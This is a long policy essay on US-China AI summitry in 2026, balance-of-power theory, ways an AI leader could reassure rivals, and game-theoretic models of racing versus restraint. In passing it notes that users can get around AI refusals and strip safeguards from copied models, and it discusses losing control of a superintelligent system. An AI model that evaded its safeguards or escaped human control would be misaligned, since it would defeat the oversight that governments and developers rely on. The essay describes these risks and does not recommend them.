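### Washington, September 2026

During a three-day visit to Washington in late September, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits.

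The channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong, the US government could explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that Washington had ordered the attack. That would work only if Beijing believed the explanation, but at present Beijing might not receive one in time.

The two accounts of the meeting differ mainly over terminology. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term. In ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson says only that China "respects the U.S. formulation", and keeps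 referring to artificial intelligence. The difference could cause trouble, because an agreement on "superintelligence" would cover ordinary chatbots in Trump's sense of the word but nothing that yet exists in Bostrom's.

Trump agreed to AI safety talks with China, but he also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress", and added that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others.

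### Shenzhen, November 2026

Three days before Xi and Trump met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Remote access may let a company use chips abroad that it cannot import. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

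Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Trump told the summit that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

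The next day Trump sounded more cooperative, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he did not say what these were. Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

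| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Incident channel; dialogue, with the next exchange by November; both sides use "super intelligence" | Incident channel; dialogue in November; China "respects" the American term |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control; no specific mechanism |

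The governments' accounts were closer together in September than in November. The military agreement Bessent described may still be real, since leaders often settle things orally and leave officials to write them down. China would also have little reason to object to it. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but nobody has published its terms. Those terms matter because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must remain human.

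In the same interview Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Public accounts do not make clear whether officials also held the separate dialogue promised for November. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the presidents will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

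### What is China trying to do?

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country" (as translated in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump thinks China wants rules in order to slow the leader down, and a country that is behind would gain from a limit that stopped the one in front. China's proposal for a world AI organisation could also be a way to slow the leader.

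But a government that was sincerely worried about uncontrolled AI would ask for much the same things. Chinese officials also have not asked for a halt to frontier development, the measure that would help them most. Both Zhong and the Qiushi article support safety measures without a slowdown. Xi also encourages open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. This would help other countries, including China, catch up, but it would not stop the United States from moving ahead.

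China may also be racing in secret. The companies' interest in self-improving AI fits this, and secrecy would make sense if Chinese leaders feared sabotage or tighter chip controls. But a secret project would need many advanced chips, which are scarce, and Study Times reports that the leading internet companies already run theirs at full capacity. China might therefore want to race but lack the chips to do so. The small number of H200 orders counts somewhat against this, because a government desperate for computing power would probably buy what it could get, even from an unreliable supplier.

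The simplest reading is that China is not racing for superintelligence, at least for now. That reading fits the government's spending, what its journals publish and its apparent patience about chips. But some of the evidence is getting old. RAND described Beijing's priorities in June 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and the warning about human survival in Qiushi. Beijing's policy could change quickly, because it depends on superintelligence seeming remote.

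All three may be partly true, since different groups in China have different priorities. Engineers at Zhipu can pursue AI self-improvement while economic planners focus on factories and diplomats seek rules that would restrain the United States.

Better evidence about where China's best chips go would help show whether China is putting deployment first or racing. If most of the chips serve customers and industry, that supports the deployment view. A few very large training runs with no obvious commercial purpose would suggest a race, especially if companies also stopped publishing their best models. Foreign intelligence services may already have some of this evidence.

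Negotiations could test the motive behind China's calls for rules. The United States could offer a limit on autonomous AI research that bound both countries from the same day, with inspections. A Chinese government mainly worried about safety should be interested, though it might still refuse inspectors for other reasons. A government that only wanted to catch up would prefer a limit just above its own companies' present level, so that American companies had to wait for them. Trump has so far shown no interest in making such an offer. If Chinese models drew level with American ones, China's position would also be evidence of its motive, because a country that wants rules only while it is behind should then lose interest in them.

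### How large is the American lead?

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney had estimated the gap at about six months, and in June RAND expected China to remain at least a close second. The lead may have grown since then, but Trump gave no source for his figure, and he cited it to explain why he would not share technology.

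The estimates also measure different things. Wildeford and Delaney estimated how far Chinese AI trailed American AI, while Bessent's "many years" referred to making chips. By the Council on Foreign Relations' figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, but that can't be converted into a lead in months without knowing how well each side uses it. Lin Junyang of Alibaba also thought American computing power might exceed China's overall. Global Times points out that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters, the values set during training. But a larger model isn't necessarily better, and American companies keep most of their best models closed.

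If AI made research ten times as fast, the difference between six months and two years would equal fifteen years of ordinary progress. Chinese leaders who believed Trump's figure and expected such a speed-up would have good reason to be alarmed and to buy every chip they could. The evidence so far suggests that they are neither alarmed nor buying every chip they can, so they probably doubt either Trump's figure or the speed-up.

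## Would other states join the leader or combine against it?

Neither the United States nor China can build the best AI alone. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan for their chips, and those factories rely on machines from the Netherlands. A state seeking decisive control would therefore need some other countries to help it, or at least not to interfere, and a rival could try to recruit the same countries against it.

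Political scientists say states are balancing when they arm or ally against the strongest or most threatening power, and bandwagoning when they side with it to share its gains or avoid its anger. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) distinguishes external balancing, or making alliances, from internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, often by copying the leader's technology and institutions. Stalin's atomic bomb project was internal balancing, and China's effort to make its own chips looks similar.

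### Power or threat?

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known balance-of-power theorist, thought that states oppose whoever becomes too strong. He wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). As Sun explains in *Balance of Power Theory in Today's International System*, Waltz reasoned that a lesser state free to choose between two coalitions joins the weaker one, because the stronger one could threaten it. On this view, a strong state's good intentions don't help much because they may change, which is the same commitment problem, except that many states face it at once.

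Stephen Walt disagreed, arguing in *The origins of alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats and not simply against power. He based this on a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. In his account, states judge a threat by another state's overall strength, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. Stuenkel (2013), in a *Book review* of Walt, notes that this explains how the United States kept alliances containing three times as many people as the Soviet Union's. The United States was rich and powerful, but it was an ocean away from Western Europe, while the Soviet army was nearby. Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, however, thinks Walt may have exaggerated the discord among Arab states when he concluded that they balanced more often than they bandwagoned.

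Waltz's and Walt's theories predict different responses to a modest American lead in AI. Waltz would expect France, India and Japan to start drifting away from Washington. Walt would expect them to consider whether Washington looked more dangerous than Beijing, and Japan at least would probably decide that it didn't. But a decisive lead would make the leader look more threatening on three of Walt's four factors. The leader would be stronger and better able to attack, and distance would protect other states less because cyberattacks work at any range. Only the leader's intentions could still reassure other states, so the two theories would predict much the same response.

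If Japan sides with the United States because it fears China, Walt would call that balancing. Kaufman and colleagues would call it bandwagoning, because they count only action meant to check the strongest state as balancing. Their stricter definition fits the question here better, since an alliance that strengthens the leader does nothing to stop it from dominating, even if its members joined out of fear of another state.

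### Why states may do neither

Stopping one state from dominating the others is a collective good. It benefits every country that would otherwise have lost its independence, whether or not that country helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to the rest.

As an invented example, suppose ten small countries would each lose 100 if the leader came to dominate. A country that joins a coalition against the leader gives up 20 and lowers the chance of domination by 5 percentage points, which reduces its own expected loss by only 5, so none of them joins. If all ten joined, the chance would fall by 50 points, and each country would reduce its expected loss by 50 while giving up 20.

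Suppose there is also a larger country with the same stake, whose joining would lower the chance by 30 points. It would gain 30 by joining and give up 20, so it would join even if nobody else did. But the leader can keep it out by offering slightly more than its net gain of 10. The ten small countries, which have no part in that bargain, would each lose 30 from it, or 300 in all.

Kaufman and colleagues draw roughly this pattern from the literature. Strong states and those close to the danger are the most likely to balance against a potential dominator. Very weak states hide or bandwagon. States in between hedge, cooperating with the potential dominator while encouraging others to bear the burden of resisting it. As Schweller points out, a state may also join the stronger side for profit as well as out of fear. An AI leader would have plenty to offer, including chips, access to its best models,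 protection against cyberattacks, and a share of the economic gains.

States may also be unsure whom to oppose. If the United States and China could both become dominant, weakening one helps the other. Kaufman and colleagues describe states that sensibly allied with a stronger but more distant power against a weaker neighbor, but in doing so helped the stronger power overcome its main rival. Japan, South Korea and India could end up in that position if they helped the United States win the AI race.

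### The historical record

Waltz believed that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". The familiar evidence comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, tested the claim on five centuries of alliances, starting in 1495. They treated Europe, where the leading power had a large army, separately from the global maritime system, where it had a large navy. Great powers in Europe often formed coalitions against the leader. They did so much less often against the leading sea power, and made more and larger alliances with it than against it. The more concentrated power was in the global system, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were, the reverse of what Waltz would predict.

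Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. They are therefore not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. The distinction is persuasive, but it rests on very few leading powers. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States led at sea for most of the five centuries studied, so peculiarities of Britain and the United States could explain much of the result.

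Kaufman and colleagues looked outside modern Europe because they thought a theory built from European history needed testing elsewhere. Their book's eight case studies include Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. According to a companion article, the cases cover more than 2,000 years of international politics. The contributors asked whether power usually ended up balanced and, where it didn't, whether states had tried to balance.

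The answer to the first question was that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Balancing failed because threatened states passed the burden of resistance to each other, pursued local quarrels, or took the aspiring hegemon's bribes. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, emphasises that an expanding state could divide its enemies' coalitions and bribe officials inside the enemy states. Qin finished conquering its rivals there in 221 BCE. States also often failed to copy the leader's reforms, because people at home who would lose from a reform resisted it.

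The wider literature was moving the same way by 2009, when Nexon reviewed four recent books in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that international relations naturally tend toward a balance of power.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because states often resist a would-be dominator, especially one with a large army next door, but not reliably in time or together. Some conditions also favour resistance more now than in the ancient cases. Most of the ancient kingdoms had no nationalism in the modern sense, and land was the main source of wealth, so each conquest made the conqueror richer. People attached to their own nation are harder to rule from outside, and Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that nationalism and the norm of self-determination helped break up Europe's colonial empires.

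### Which kind of power would an AI leader be?

The United States resembles the sea powers Levy and Thompson studied, because it is far from most other great powers and its AI companies want customers abroad. If its lead in AI consists of better products, the history of sea powers suggests that most countries will complain but still buy them.

Other states tolerated British naval supremacy partly because the Royal Navy couldn't march on their capitals. If AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to disable foreign armed forces from a distance, that state could threaten distant countries as seriously as a land power threatens its neighbours. There is no very close precedent in the five centuries after 1495.

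AI might also make conquests easier to keep. Kaufman and colleagues argue that empires grew larger and lasted longer when rulers found better ways to administer territory and communicate across it. AI surveillance and administration could be the next such improvement. If machines can replace the local informers, clerks and police a conqueror would otherwise need, nationalism would protect people from foreign rule less than it did in the twentieth century.

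China might meet more resistance as the leader, since it has a large army and many neighbours, but countries near a much stronger state don't always ally against it. In the East Asian case study, Korea and Vietnam lived for long periods under the loose overlordship of Ming China. David Kang, who wrote the study, attributes the system's stability to trade and ideas about Chinese civilisation as well as to the distribution of power. The precedent is weak, because present-day Vietnam and Korea are much more attached to their independence.

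Powers at Europe's edges also helped maintain its balance. When one state threatened to take over the centre, Russia and later the United States entered the contest and restored the balance. All the world's powers are now in the same system, so no outside power is left to do this.

### Would a coalition form in time?

European states fought revolutionary and Napoleonic France in one coalition after another from 1792 to 1815. Western states signed the North Atlantic Treaty four years after the Second World War, although the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe when the war ended. States that started negotiating a coalition after an intelligence explosion had begun would probably be too late, unless the explosion stalled.

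A coalition against the leader would also struggle to match it. William Wohlforth has long stressed that an alliance doesn't change how power is distributed among individual states. Allies can combine armies more easily than AI models, because ten mediocre models don't add up to an excellent one. They could pool their chips to train an excellent model if they agreed where to put it and who would control it. But even a coalition of every other country would have had only a third as much AI computing power as America in 2025, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures, and most of that was in China.

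There may be no intelligence explosion. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage. It puts the American lead over China at two or three months, down from the year or more once assumed. It gives no source for that figure, and a small lead would strengthen its case for shifting effort from the frontier to everyday use. If it is right, other countries have years to form a coalition but much less reason to do so. If an intelligence explosion does happen, they will need a coalition more and have less time to build one.

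### What states have done so far

Pax Silica, an American-led grouping, is meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first meeting, in December 2025, included officials from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. They may have come mainly to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals, but by the strict definition they are bandwagoning, because the arrangement strengthens the country already ahead. It partly resembles the alliance of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024, though the Emirates' presence shows that members need not be democracies.

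Washington also wants its partners to buy American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of chips, models and software, and the Emirates had already agreed that May to host a huge data centre campus using American chips. A partner gets computing power it couldn't have built, but it still needs Washington's permission to buy replacement chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule capping the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, including friendly ones such as Poland and Switzerland. Trump's officials scrapped the rule in May, before it took effect, but a later president could bring back something like it.

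China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump had left before the leaders met. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the body could set rules for AI and promote cooperation, and that Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai. Xi wants AI to be a "public good for the international community", which should appeal to countries that worry about access. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. If the United States stayed out, the organisation could help its members share technology but could not limit the leader.

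The other leaders at that summit did not choose a side. Their joint declaration dropped the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, which suited Washington. Analysts told Dawn that the members didn't want to suggest that America was undermining free trade while China protected it. South Korea is a near-textbook case of hedging. Its president signed seven agreements with Xi, including a currency swap, although the United States is his country's main military protector. A month later, South Korea attended the first Pax Silica meeting.

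Chinese open models give other countries another way to hedge. According to The Cipher Brief, they are fast becoming the default basis in poorer countries for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government controls itself. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 variants. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it depends on Alibaba to keep releasing better ones.

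Richer countries are also trying to own more of the technology. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large shared computing centres. That September, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model. These efforts are small compared with those of American technology firms, whose planned AI spending The Cipher Brief puts at over $500 billion a year. Europe's new centres would also mostly run on American-designed chips. The European projects could provide a tolerable substitute if someone cut Europeans off from American AI, but they are not an attempt to catch up with the leader.

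The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on its governance. The Security Council held a high-level debate on AI the following month, and Altman and Amodei briefed it in September 2026. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions on a state, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it could hardly act against either country's bid. The scientific panel may be more useful. States hesitate to combine against a leader partly because they can't tell how serious the danger is, and a scientific assessment that many governments trust would give them a common starting point.

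### Is any of this balancing?

A government can want data centres for the same economic reasons it wants car factories. A fair test of whether it is responding to the prospect of someone dominating through AI is whether it would have taken the same step if it expected nobody ever to do so.

| Step | Reason without any fear of dominance | Effect on a leader's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Reliable supplies | Strengthens the United States |
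| Buying American AI | Growth, cheaper computing | Strengthens the United States |
| European computing centres | Jobs, research, bargaining with suppliers | Small; some independence |
| Adopting Chinese open models | Low price, local control | Small; helps Chinese firms |
| World AI organisation | Influence, access to technology | Large only if the leader joined |
| UN panel and dialogue | Shared knowledge | Indirect |

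Every step in the table has an ordinary explanation, and the first two would help an American bid. Fear of dominance may also play a part, because a government can have several motives for the same data centre. But Europe's wish for independence is older than the AI race. Kaufman and colleagues quote the French foreign minister saying in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power.

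Some scholars would count these diplomatic and economic measures as "soft balancing", meaning attempts to restrain a dominant state without forming a military alliance against it. Critics reply that such behaviour is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. The critics have the better case with AI so far, because if buying servers counts as resistance to domination, almost any country could be said to be resisting.

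Clearer evidence of opposition would be a step that harmed a government's own interests and made sense only if it feared the leader. It might refuse to sell the leader chipmaking equipment, turn down cheap American computing power for security reasons, or sign a defence pact that treated an AI takeover as an attack. No government has publicly taken any of these steps against the United States because of its AI lead.

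### Who could slow the leader down?

The states with the most leverage control steps in chipmaking that nobody else can easily take over. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory used with them, and Japan provides essential chemicals and equipment. If any one of these supplies stopped, far fewer new AI chips could be made.

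An embargo would take effect slowly, though. Existing chips would keep working, as they would after an attack on Taiwan, so an embargo could prevent a bid still some years away but might not stop one that was nearly complete. The leader could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, which is one reason Washington has been able to restrict their sale to China, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the United States for their defence. The countries best placed to stop an American bid are therefore among those with the most to lose from a quarrel with America. They would find it easier to act against China. The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted sales of chipmaking equipment there.

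The Gulf states have some bargaining power because data centres need a great deal of electricity and Gulf states can supply it quickly. An American company that lost a site in Abu Dhabi would be inconvenienced, but it could eventually build elsewhere. Gulf governments can probably use their energy to get better terms from the leader, but they could not use it to stop the leader.

The European Union's main source of leverage is its market. A company that wants to sell to 450 million people has to take European rules seriously, and it needs revenue to pay for its next model. The EU has less leverage over a company that keeps its best system for its own research, and hardly any over a government-funded project. Companies can also have leverage over governments. Foreign governments have already asked for access to restricted models, and it is harder to threaten a company with a fine while asking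 it for access.

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer of their own. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries to act together instead of competing for a great power's favour. His speech covered much more than AI, but people who write about AI have made similar suggestions. Some want a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. Others want middle powers to bargain together for access and inspections. Some AI safety campaigners go further and want trade restrictions against any country that tries to build superintelligence.

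A joint laboratory might produce a good model, but its members would be unlikely to overtake the leader with about a tenth of the world's computing power among them. They could still use the model to understand the technology and to defend their own networks. Daniel Deudney, another contributor to Kaufman and colleagues' book, argues that small ancient republics could make up for their size by binding themselves into stable confederations. But as long as the members stayed independent, each was tempted to let the others do the work.

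The Cipher Brief recommends instead that Washington organise the cooperation by working with Australia, Japan, the European Union and South Korea on safety standards and the chip supply chain, and by negotiating enforceable safety agreements. Such a group might make AI safer and American policy more predictable, but it couldn't easily act against an American bid for control because the United States would be running it.

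Bargaining through the supply chain looks more promising than building a rival, because the members don't need to be good at making AI and there might not need to be many of them. In the earlier example, each small country stayed out because its own contribution hardly mattered. The Netherlands is also small, but its contribution matters a great deal because nobody can replace ASML within a few years. If three or four such states committed to stop supplying any project, American or Chinese, that crossed an agreed line, their commitment would matter more than a declaration by fifty others.

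States that wanted to combine against the leader would have to agree before the crisis on what line it must not cross and how to check whether it had, for the same reasons that make sabotage hard to time. They would also have to share the harm from retaliation, or the leader could offer one of them a separate deal. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would want to know who would defend them against China if they angered the United States. Until they know, they will probably stay with the United States even if they dislike the size of its lead.

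## Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A state that leads in AI could try to reassure its rivals as well as defend itself against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say that rivals most fear "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They define restraint as a policy of not trampling even when it would be easy, and ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would follow this policy.

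They recommend that the United States consider restraint for its own sake. A preventive war would do great harm even to the winner, so it may be worth giving up the ability to dominate others to avoid one.

The rival may not need much reassurance. It may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to trample the rival. If the rival gives each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, it sees about a 22 percent chance of being trampled. Reassurance that halved only the last estimate would cut that to about 11 percent, which might be low enough to keep the rival from attacking.

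### Why a promise is not enough

A promise is easy to make, so a leader that planned to break it would make it too. Patell and Guest add two problems that are especially bad with AI. The "power shift" problem is that present behaviour reveals little about how a country would act once other states could no longer restrain it. The prospect of losing a trillion dollars might deter a government from breaking a promise today but mean little to it once AI had multiplied its economy. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. A rival could correctly judge the current president to be peaceful and still not know what the next one would want, or what this one would want after gaining so much power.

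A promise about the American government's AI might also not cover AI built by companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

A public promise reassures rivals somewhat more than a private one, because breaking it damages a country's reputation. But in Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the damage exceeds what even an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rivals. If dominance is worth 100 to that government and the damage from breaking its word is 30, it will make the promise, wait, and break it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments can't do much to a country that no longer needs them.

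Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help either. Restrained and aggressive governments both want to avoid a preventive war, so both would spend the money, and the aggressive one has more to gain from being trusted. The leader needs either spending that it recovers only if it behaves well, or a way to make it impossible to trample its rivals.

### The proposed remedy

Patell and Guest would combine many measures, most of them weak on their own. They start with diplomacy. Diplomats can point out shared gains, such as cures for diseases, and negotiate stronger commitments. Regular talks also give a rival some chance to notice if American aims are changing, and let American officials find out whether the rival believes them.

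American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The AI would then refuse to help violate that sovereignty. But users often get around such refusals, and someone with a copy of the model can easily remove them. Another option is to build limits into AI chips so that systems running on them can't acquire the most threatening abilities, but that technology may take several years to develop.

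The government could also change its own institutions. It could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty, restrict who may use a model without its safeguards, and audit every case in which safeguards are removed. At least for weapons derived from AI, it could end the waivers that let the Secretary of Defense tell only a few people in Congress about the most secret weapons programmes. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before using force, and end the exceptions that let presidents notify only eight members of covert action.

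Depending on their wording, such laws might not cover attacks by AI weapons. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack carried out by machines in an afternoon would not meet that definition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

The most ambitious measures are speculative. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it abused its power over others. If the property were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many American AI chips indefinitely in a country the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy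 them if the United States broke its word. The chips would have to be so valuable that losing them would matter even to a country with powerful AI, and an aggressive United States might try to take them back by force. If the host was ready to destroy them quickly, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

"Active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To be reassured, a rival would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with them, that they made up a large part of the American arsenal, and that no unrestricted replacements existed. The sensors would also have to be impossible for either side to fool. A missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location.

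Finally, the United States could arrange for some of its own assets to shut down automatically if it struck first. For example, a switch could cut power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause one.

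Even if these measures worked for today's AI, that AI might help build a successor without the limits, or design a weapon that the army could use without any AI. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the speculative measures now, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They expect restraint to help with a rival that is unsure about American power and intentions, but a rival convinced of the worst about both would be much harder to reassure.

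### When would both sides hold back?

The leader and a rival could also agree not to seek a decisive advantage. Whether such an agreement would last depends on what each side expects to gain by breaking it. The table gives one country's payoffs in an invented example, and the other country's are the same.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

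Suppose racing alone is worth 3. Each country then prefers to match the other's choice, which makes this a trust dilemma. If the other country restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

If a country that races alone gets 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a country gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. More trust would not help, because a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

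Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Calls for an American Manhattan Project rest on the belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this belief for the sake of argument, but argue that it makes racing a bad idea. If the advantage would be decisive, rivals have reason to attack before the project succeeds. Progress would also have to be very fast, or rivals would keep up, and that speed would leave little time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people who did control it would also have enormous power at home.

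In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0 (if their table is read to match their description of the game). With these numbers, restraint looks easy, because a country should restrain if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing so. This is why they think even quite imperfect inspections could be enough.

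They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it. It considers an uncontrolled system and a dominant China equally bad, so it builds superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse that choice.

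Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, leave open which game the countries are in. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the risk of catastrophe is greater. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma if *c* is larger.

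For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a gain worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the loss from the catastrophe is 10, both countries accelerate. If the loss is 24, the model's payoffs imply that each country should be cautious when it thinks the other is more than 16/24, or two-thirds, likely to be cautious. If the loss is 144, that threshold falls to one-ninth. The invented example and Katzke and Futerman's version therefore differ mainly in how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the gain from winning.

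The two papers disagree about how the prize and the danger are related. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, though they list this as a limitation. On that assumption, if the gap between winning and losing doubles to 160, accelerating gains 32, and a cost of 24 no longer prevents a race. Katzke and Futerman think that what makes the prize decisive also makes losing control more likely and more harmful. If the cost also doubled, to 48, the countries would still be in a trust dilemma and need to be two-thirds sure of each other.

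Abraham and colleagues also assume that the loser benefits as AGI spreads, while Katzke and Futerman assume that the loser is at the winner's mercy. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want to survive, not to dominate others. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would gain more by racing alone and might be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Some governments may think this way, since some proposals for an American lead, such as Amodei's in 2024, would have used superiority to change how other countries are governed.

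Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a decisive prize would come with greater danger. But governments act on the danger they perceive, and Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" in November 2026. If one government thinks the danger is small, it will race, and in both models the other should race too, however worried it is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which may be the least realistic part of their model.

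They also consider countries that invest round after round until AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 6 more than caution if AGI arrives that round, but 1 less in each round it doesn't. If each country sticks to its choice throughout, caution is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in seven. A promise of restraint that holds while AGI seems far off could therefore fail as AGI gets close.

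For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. For Abraham and colleagues, it means that both countries go more slowly but one still wins, so the loser needs to know how the winner will treat it.

### Which guarantees would survive success?

A guarantee to the loser can remove the advantage of racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that races alone gets 5 and its restrained rival gets 0. If the winner had to give the loser 2, the winner would get 3 and the loser 2. Restraint would then never be worse than racing, and would be better if there was any chance that the other country would restrain. But the winner would have to honor the guarantee after it had won, when there might be nobody able to force it to.

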